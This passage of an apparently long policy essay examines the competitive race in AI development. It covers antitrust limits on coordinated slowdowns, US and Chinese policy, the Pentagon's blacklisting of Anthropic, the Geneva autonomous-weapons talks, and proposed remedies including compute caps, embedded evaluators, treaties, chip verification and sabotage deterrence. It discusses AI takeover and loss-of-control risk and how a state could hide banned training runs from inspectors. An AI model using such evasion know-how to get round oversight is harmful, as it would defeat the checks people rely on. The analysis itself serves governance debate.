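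Self-interest also doesn't make a proposal wrong. Chemical companies sold the substitutes for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. The critics' evidence about motives is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether slower development would be safer.

### Slowing down alone

The critics' simplest objection is that a company that thinks AI is moving too fast can slow down on its own. Antitrust law does not forbid it. Anthropic argued in June that a lone pause would mainly change who led the field. That argument is weaker for a company that is ahead, as Anthropic was by Karpf's account. But Anthropic also warned that a lone pause would give the public no new way to decide what should happen next, and that a slowdown could leave everybody less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up.

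The steps Anthropic took in November are partly a concession to this objection, and they suggest how much the company is willing to do alone. It adopted a 14-day wait for itself, but Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Competition is the obvious explanation for the gap, though a company might also start with a short wait to find out how well it works.

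Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This counts against the idea that investors punish every sign of caution, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may only have thought the delays too short to matter.

Mowshowitz argues, more harshly, that Anthropic's Race to the Top pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, the best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In June his company had said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the option without wanting to use it yet, but a rival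 deciding whether to trust Anthropic's offer to pause would probably notice the difference.

### A law that works as intended

Antitrust law was doing its normal job when it hindered the companies, and no institution had broken down, as in the example of the smoky town's market. Courts refuse to consider justifications for limits on output because industries have often invented them. The engineers' safety argument, for example, also protected their fees.

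Antitrust law is an obstacle mainly because no statute requires developers to stop at certain danger thresholds. If Congress passed one, Felstead explains, the legal problem would largely disappear, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. A statute would also answer much of the critics' case, because elected officials would set the limits. Weakening antitrust law would instead leave the decision with the companies, which have the most to gain from limits that wrongly favour them.

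The law probably contributed less to the failure than one would think from the argument over waivers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together for weeks without a waiver. Each company was also free to slow down alone, but none took a step that required much sacrifice. They had no reliable way to check each other's training runs, and the president opposed them. All four companies in the lawsuit are American, so no exemption could have bound their Chinese competitors. Even with a waiver in September, they would still have had to solve these problems.

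A company can show that the law is holding it back by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific written plan that sets out the trigger, checks and penalties. Asking would carry some risk, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* treat such questions as evidence of guilt. But it would be a far smaller sacrifice than pausing, and it would show which companies had terms they were ready to accept.

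## How governments have handled the AI rivalry

Only governments could hold American and Chinese developers to a common pace, but race models give little reason to expect that they will. These models predict that each government will treat the other as a reason not to slow down, resist binding limits on weapons it hopes to lead in, and avoid restricting its own companies. American policy mostly fits these predictions, but in the summer of 2026 the US government twice restricted or delayed access to American companies' best AI models.

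### The American case for not slowing down

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summarized the American position. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent's argument assumes that falling behind would make everything else irrelevant, and it predicts that China would refuse to pause. If the assumption is right, the United States is in something like Tan's race, where the loser gets almost nothing. The prediction is harder to defend. As far as is publicly known, no American government has offered China a pause that both sides could check, so nobody knows whether China would refuse one. Even if it did, American developers could reduce the danger for a while by using up some of their lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's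 model.

The policy is older than Bessent's remark. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes the plan as an attempt to shield industry from hard regulation, and adds that President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The plan also called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, and for government tests of the most capable models. These measures slow developers only a little, so even a government determined to win has no reason to reject them.

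The more serious American argument is that a pause nobody could verify would leave the side that kept to it vulnerable. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept any arrangement that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. But American companies guard their weights closely too, so refusing this kind of inspection is weak evidence that China is set on racing. Other checks, such as counting chips, would not require anyone to hand over a model. Chatham House also sees no reason for the United States to want a treaty, since it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself if it chooses.

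### Chinese policy on paper

In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, told officials to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI and to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That plan supports the view that China is racing. The "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus more on using AI than on reaching the frontier first. Their targets are for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would probably care less about how many people and factories were using AI agents in 2027.

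China's best-known statement for foreign audiences is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, so Chinese diplomats can cite it both to support safety and to attack American export controls. It sets no limit on how fast China's own developers may advance.

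The Chinese government delays its own companies' AI products at home. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the public, and their models' output must uphold "core socialist values". The rules are mainly meant for political control, but a government that can delay a chatbot because of its political content could presumably also enforce a safety pause if its leaders wanted one.

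Spending figures do not show what China intends either. Chatham House cites a forecast that Chinese investment in AI would grow by 48 per cent to $98 billion in 2025, compared with $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, and a country might invest heavily in AI for ordinary economic reasons. Governments also write some policy papers to impress foreigners, and they would not mention a secret programme in any of them. China's published documents are consistent with a country that wants to lead an industry and resents American attempts to stop it. Such a country might or might not accept a joint slowdown, so the documents neither confirm nor refute Bessent's prediction.

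### Is it really an arms race?

Some researchers have long objected to the phrase "AI arms race". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. Leaders who believe they are in a race may cut back on safety and stop talking to the other side, and their rivals will notice and respond. In Richardson's equations, talk of a race would raise both reaction coefficients.

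Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made a different objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars define an arms race as rapid, competitive growth in military forces or budgets, and AI took up only a small part of military spending. He also thought AI was more like electricity or the computer than a missile, since most of its uses are civilian. He still feared that armed forces would deploy systems before testing them properly because they expected their rivals to do the same, and that machines reacting to each other could speed up a battle beyond human control.

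Events since 2021 have weakened his objection in the military field. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in war, though not yet on a large scale. American officials themselves now call the contest a race, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its progress.

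The commercial contest still looks different from an arms race. The largest cloud-computing companies are investing mainly to sell services, and Chatham House cites an industry estimate that their capital investments would reach $527 billion in 2026. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Eisenhower probably would not have allowed sales of missile parts to the Soviet Union on such terms. Washington has since tightened other chip controls.

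The contest between AI companies can therefore fairly be called a "race" if the word means giving up safety for speed, but "arms race" fits only the competition in weapons. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is harder to judge. Bessent's statement is exactly the kind of talk that worried them, but nobody can observe what China would have done if American officials had spoken differently.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

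The American armed forces began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. This chronology comes from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

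The government could have let its contract with Anthropic end. Instead of ordinary procurement channels, it chose a rarely used security law, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation.

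The government mainly argues that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose maker may limit it during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

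Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits did not block anything it planned to do at the time, and the dispute was over who decides how the military may use Claude. An army can reasonably want to keep that decision, since its plans may change in a war.

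The argument about reliability is awkward for the government, though, because a model too unpredictable to trust in the Pentagon's computers is also a poor choice for a weapon that fires without human approval, as Anthropic had argued. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

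Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Provisionally blocked the designation under a defence procurement law |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the procurement-law designation as illegal retaliation, and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors |
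| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one |

The judges in Washington gave far more weight to national security. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin examined the government's evidence for its actions and wrote that "the record is slim". Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but did not let it punish contractors for unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

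On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on.

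Race models can explain part of this. When a customer as large as the Pentagon punishes suppliers for limiting how their products are used, suppliers with fewer limits gain an advantage. But the dispute can also be explained without a foreign rival. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's views on AI safety, and buyers ordinarily want to control what they buy. Anthropic kept its limits despite the penalty, and its revenue kept growing, because it has many other customers. A supplier that sold mostly to the armed forces would have found it much harder to refuse.

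### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement. The countries met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating.

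Most of the governments involved wanted a binding law on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Russia contended that those laws already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary standards. It proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

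Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one country can block them. Russia used this power on the first day by objecting to the agenda, and it kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates carried on informally. Magnus Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the changes to the text in closed talks. The table is based on his article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

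| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding |
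| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

On 21 November, the negotiators announced that they had agreed on the last version. A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. That decision will again need consensus.

The majority made nearly all the concessions because of the voting rule. Under consensus, a treaty's supporters had to accept whatever the least willing government would agree to or get no decision at all, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters feared going home with nothing. More supporters would not have helped, because 127 countries could not have overruled Russia any more than 98 could. Løvold reports that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 members could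 have started negotiations without Russia. The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia against. Such resolutions are not binding.

The consensus rule explains the mandate's wording better than it explains what armies will do. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had joined the United States in resisting binding rules. A majority vote might have produced a treaty that few of these countries joined. Similarly, the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which supporters negotiated outside the convention. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, as the security dilemma would predict. Consensus has worked when no major power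 badly wanted the weapon. In 1995 the convention banned lasers designed to blind people, but it has passed no new weapons law in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

China has spoken in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but its position paper that year defined them very narrowly. The definition covered only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once launched and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would barely restrict China.

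Defenders of the outcome can point to some progress. The 2023 mandate asked experts only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research (2026), *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*), while the new one asks for the instrument itself. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross disagreed, regretting the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)). Both judgements are reasonable, but two years is a long time given how much AI changed in 2026, and Russia and the United States will still have a veto at the end of it.

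### When Washington did step in

The American government has also held back its own developers. In the summer of 2026 it twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes both interventions to fears of cyberattacks. Officials publicly opposed anything like a licensing agency for AI but privately admitted that they could not leave the companies entirely alone.

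A government that believed any delay would hand victory to China would not have restricted the model. The United States probably acted because a model that can break into American computer systems threatens it whatever China does. Restricting the model was therefore worthwhile even without an agreement, just as cutting CFCs was in the 1980s. The risk of losing control of a future superintelligence is harder to demonstrate, and officials may not act on it until it looks equally immediate.

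The two interventions are weak evidence that Washington would accept a real slowdown. They affected who could use the models, not how fast companies trained new ones. Axios calls them "improvised regulation", and developers cannot plan for the next one without a published danger threshold. The interventions also came only months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what its models could do, which suggests that the government accepts limits on AI when it chooses them itself.

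### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have tried to get agreement on general principles. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, and the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

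Shared alerts could still be useful, because a company that learned quickly of an accident like OpenAI's in July could check its own systems for the same weakness. But an alert comes after an accident, and it doesn't show how fast a rival is training its next model.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to include more countries. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, so far only a proposal, would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

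The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a compact there could include the governments missing from Paris. The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States and China signed a similar statement in 2023, the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not require anyone to slow down. Burnham will probably find it easy to get both countries to sign up to the principle of human control, which China's initiative already contains. Independent checks will be much harder to secure. Chatham House expects China to refuse outside access to its models, and the United States has so far preferred to decide for itself when to intervene.

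## Proposed remedies for AI and the evidence for them

The right remedy for the AI race depends on which failure keeps it going. If developers are willing to slow down but cannot tell whether their rivals have done so, better information may be enough. If each developer would gain by racing no matter what the others did, they need a law with penalties. American law can restrain American companies, but no law binds both the United States and China, so the rivalry between them calls for a treaty or some kind of deterrence. Most of the detailed proposals date from the second half of 2026, and nobody has tried them at full scale. The best evidence about them comes from models of races and from older industries.

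### Reporting how companies use their chips

A company can announce that it is slowing down and then carry on in secret, because outsiders see only the models it releases. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to publish regular reports on how it uses its computing power. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took. It would then publish separate totals for the jobs that help make AI more capable and for all other jobs, and an independent auditor would check them.

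In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to making AI more capable, 19 per cent to serving customers and 4 per cent to other research, such as safety. They propose capping the share for capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027. By their rough estimate, this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to agree on something more durable.

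Sorting the jobs is the hardest step, since work that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job that helps capabilities at all as capabilities research, which makes relabelling harder but might discourage some safety research. Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them fairly easy to game (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*). A cap on a share also weakens as a company grows. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces capabilities research to about a quarter, but a company that acquired a little over four times as many chips could do as much of it as before.

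In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a rule under which auditors would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would therefore be giving the improvements to its rivals.

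Fudenberg and Koh's model supports regular disclosure. With the numbers used earlier, firms facing a fairly low hazard could keep to a safe pace if they noticed a breach within 8 months, and they had longer when the hazard was greater. Quarterly reports would meet that standard, though Leicht wonders how much could go wrong between two of them in 2027. Disclosure without a cap could also backfire. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams took more risks when they learned they were close together, and a report showing that a rival had put everything into capabilities research might have the same effect.

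### Evaluators inside the companies

Reports on computing power show how much research a company does but not how dangerous that research is. Evaluators who work inside the company can examine its models and safeguards directly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

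*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had just called for slower progress, so its publication is a small sign that the evaluators are independent.

Other industries give more reason for caution. New York's garages passed polluting cars because drivers could take their business elsewhere, and Boeing employees who acted for the regulator did not tell it about a dangerous test. METR's evaluators are more independent than Boeing's because they do not work for the company they evaluate, but Anthropic chose them and no law requires it to keep them. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit outside evaluators. If a public body also assigned and paid the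 evaluators, they would have less reason to please the company.

### State laws and a regulator for AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on large AI developers, but only California's is in force so far. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
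|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws address missing information more than competition. A developer that publishes its framework and reports its accidents can still develop AI as fast as it likes. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. The Illinois audits may achieve more, provided the auditors don't depend on the companies for future business.

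Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported such laws because the risks were still too unclear for detailed rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. The government could block a model that failed.

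The history of American airlines is good evidence for this approach. Competition after 1978 did no visible harm to safety while a public regulator had the power to ground planes, but the same regulator failed on the 737 MAX when it relied on Boeing's staff. Amodei would also allow private testers that the government authorises and inspects. New York's garages were also state-licensed private testers, so the government should not let developers choose their own testers.

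A regulator would also need a standard, and aviation is a less useful model for this because engineers understand planes much better than anyone understands AI. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a company to keep its risk of causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe below 1 per cent each month. A company that stayed at that limit would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe within a year. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell whether a company meets the limit.

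### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's proposed speed limit avoids some of these judgements. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

The time a developer loses depends on how much the new model would speed up its research. If the model would double the speed, the developer spends the 60-day wait on work it could have finished in 30 days, so it loses 30 days. If the model would speed up research by only 10 per cent, the developer loses between five and six days. The rule therefore hardly affects ordinary progress, and slows a developer most when AI is speeding up AI research the most.

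Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very wide range, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

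By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If both are right, the postponement set Anthropic back substantially in the race while barely delaying dangerous capabilities. The Straits Times reports that it also helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems.

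All these delays are short compared with those in Gan's model, where a common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest added 51 months to the most dangerous period. Amodei's limit would add at most about a tenth of that. The comparison is rough and is not independent evidence, because Gan took the racing speed from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the waiting period to begin only when the company releases the model to the public, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). Patel reasons that a company that cannot trust its safeguards against misuse certainly should not let the model build its successor. His rule would make it harder for a company to get far ahead in secret, but it would penalise companies for holding back a model that is dangerous in public hands. For example, it would have kept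 Mythos out of AI research during the four months that Anthropic held the model back.

### Treaties between the United States and China

The most detailed international plan is Plan A, the course recommended in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Under an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", each government also keeps its newest data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so that neither could break it and keep the advantage.

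Past limits on weapons usually held when a government could gain little by cheating secretly before others responded. Plan A is meant to create that condition. If everyone can read the research, a government has fewer secret advances to exploit, and if it can lose its best computers, it gains less from breaking the deal. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. A story in which the plan succeeds shows that its parts could work together, but not that either government would agree to it.

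Open research reassures honest parties, but it would also help dishonest ones. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers come close to building AI that keeps learning after its release, and companies all over the world soon notice. People then worry that the breakthrough would greatly help any secret project.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes a stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating on the treaty easier. Without the research ban, better algorithms would let developers do more with each permitted operation. The institute thinks its plan would be technically sufficient today, but concedes that new methods could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

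Proposals for an international AI agency usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. An essay in Just Security supports the idea but points out that nuclear energy involves particular materials and processes, while AI covers a vast range of activities. It adds that governments negotiated the nuclear agency's founding agreement when Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still recent. The American and Chinese governments have made a much smaller start. Amodei mentions in a footnote that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

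### Finding hidden computers

Either treaty would depend mainly on monitoring chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are easier to monitor than software because inspectors can measure computing power and only a few companies have large amounts of it. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, also makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten verification methods into three groups.

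| Method | Examples | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Satellite images, energy use, customs records, whistleblowers | A modest data centre inside an ordinary factory |
| Inspectors on site | Counting chips, inspecting chip factories, questioning developers | Chips and buildings that nobody declared |
| Checks built into chips | Automatic reports of a chip's location or use | Older chips without the feature, or chips that someone has altered |

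*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, but inspectors could do it by checking a sample of the work. Suppose a government secretly uses 1 per cent of its declared computing time for a banned training run and falsifies the records. If inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen pieces of recorded work, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

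AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a banned run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is plausible for declared data centres, but inspectors cannot take samples in a building they don't know about.

The size of a secret project depends on the treaty's limit. If each Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in 2024, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 8,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, the size at which California's law begins to apply. They would need roughly 11 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Under the institute's limit of 10²⁴, a hundred chips could complete a banned run within ten months. A low limit leaves more room for error about the danger but requires much closer surveillance. The institute would therefore monitor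 any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit into two servers.

Countries would also have trouble proving that they comply, because a government can show inspectors a data centre but cannot easily show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this as one of the main difficulties, along with the conflict between openness and security that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. An inspector with enough access to check a model might also be able to steal it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a system that would check how chips are used while protecting users' privacy, but the design is only a first version.

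Researchers from both countries have at least begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines methods based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that some are much more mature than others. Secret projects remain the largest gap in verification. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the plan's team had differing intuitions about such projects and is still very uncertain.

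### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The standoff requires no trust and, according to the paper, the great powers are already in it.

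Deterrence by sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, because neither side then has to rush to use them. Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, but governments will want to protect theirs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends that the United States build a heavily secured project and disrupt similar projects abroad. If China did the same, each side would have a reason to attack before the other's defences were ready.

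Sabotage also depends on good intelligence. A government that overestimated a rival's AI as badly as American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960 could bomb a data centre needlessly. Progress from better algorithms would be even harder to detect than missiles. Sabotage makes more sense as a penalty for breaking an agreement, as in Plan A, because inspections would first give each side better information.

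### If a less careful rival takes the lead

A limit on American companies alone could pass the lead to less careful developers. *America First* suggests that the United States could slow down by itself because no other country can yet produce a frontier model. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer discoveries to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an American official said Washington considers such copying the main reason for China's recent gains, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several factors.

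Chinese developers may also be more tightly regulated than the objection assumes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations, which require models to be registered and tested, as the most extensive in the world, and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. But the rules mainly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that Chinese developers take care to prevent a loss of control over AI.

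These replies justify a short slowdown better than a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause capabilities research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if China refused a deal. Amodei relies more on keeping advanced chips away from China. That would preserve the lead for longer, but it may make Chinese leaders less willing to accept inspectors.

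### The danger of concentrated power

An agency that can stop any AI project could use that power to punish critics or help its friends. A federal judge has already found that the American government retaliated against Anthropic for the company's views on AI safety. Amodei would let officials block models only for the four dangers on his list, and he wants protections against political favouritism. He doubts that either governments or companies can be trusted with full control of very capable AI.

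A cap on computing power gives officials little discretion to abuse, though companies may find ways around it. A limit on total risk is a better target in principle, but someone has to judge the risk, and Lifland and colleagues accept that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse that judgement. The cap is therefore the better choice for people who fear the state more than the companies.

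The AI Futures Project replies that an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. If the winner controlled its superintelligence, a tiny group, or even one person, would command the world's only superintelligence for some months. Plan A would spread the technology among dozens of companies in several countries, but it would still need a lasting authority over the world's computing power. Bostrom's worry about a global institution with no competitor to correct it would apply to that authority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would also threaten free inquiry, because officials would decide which research is allowed.

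### The cost of waiting

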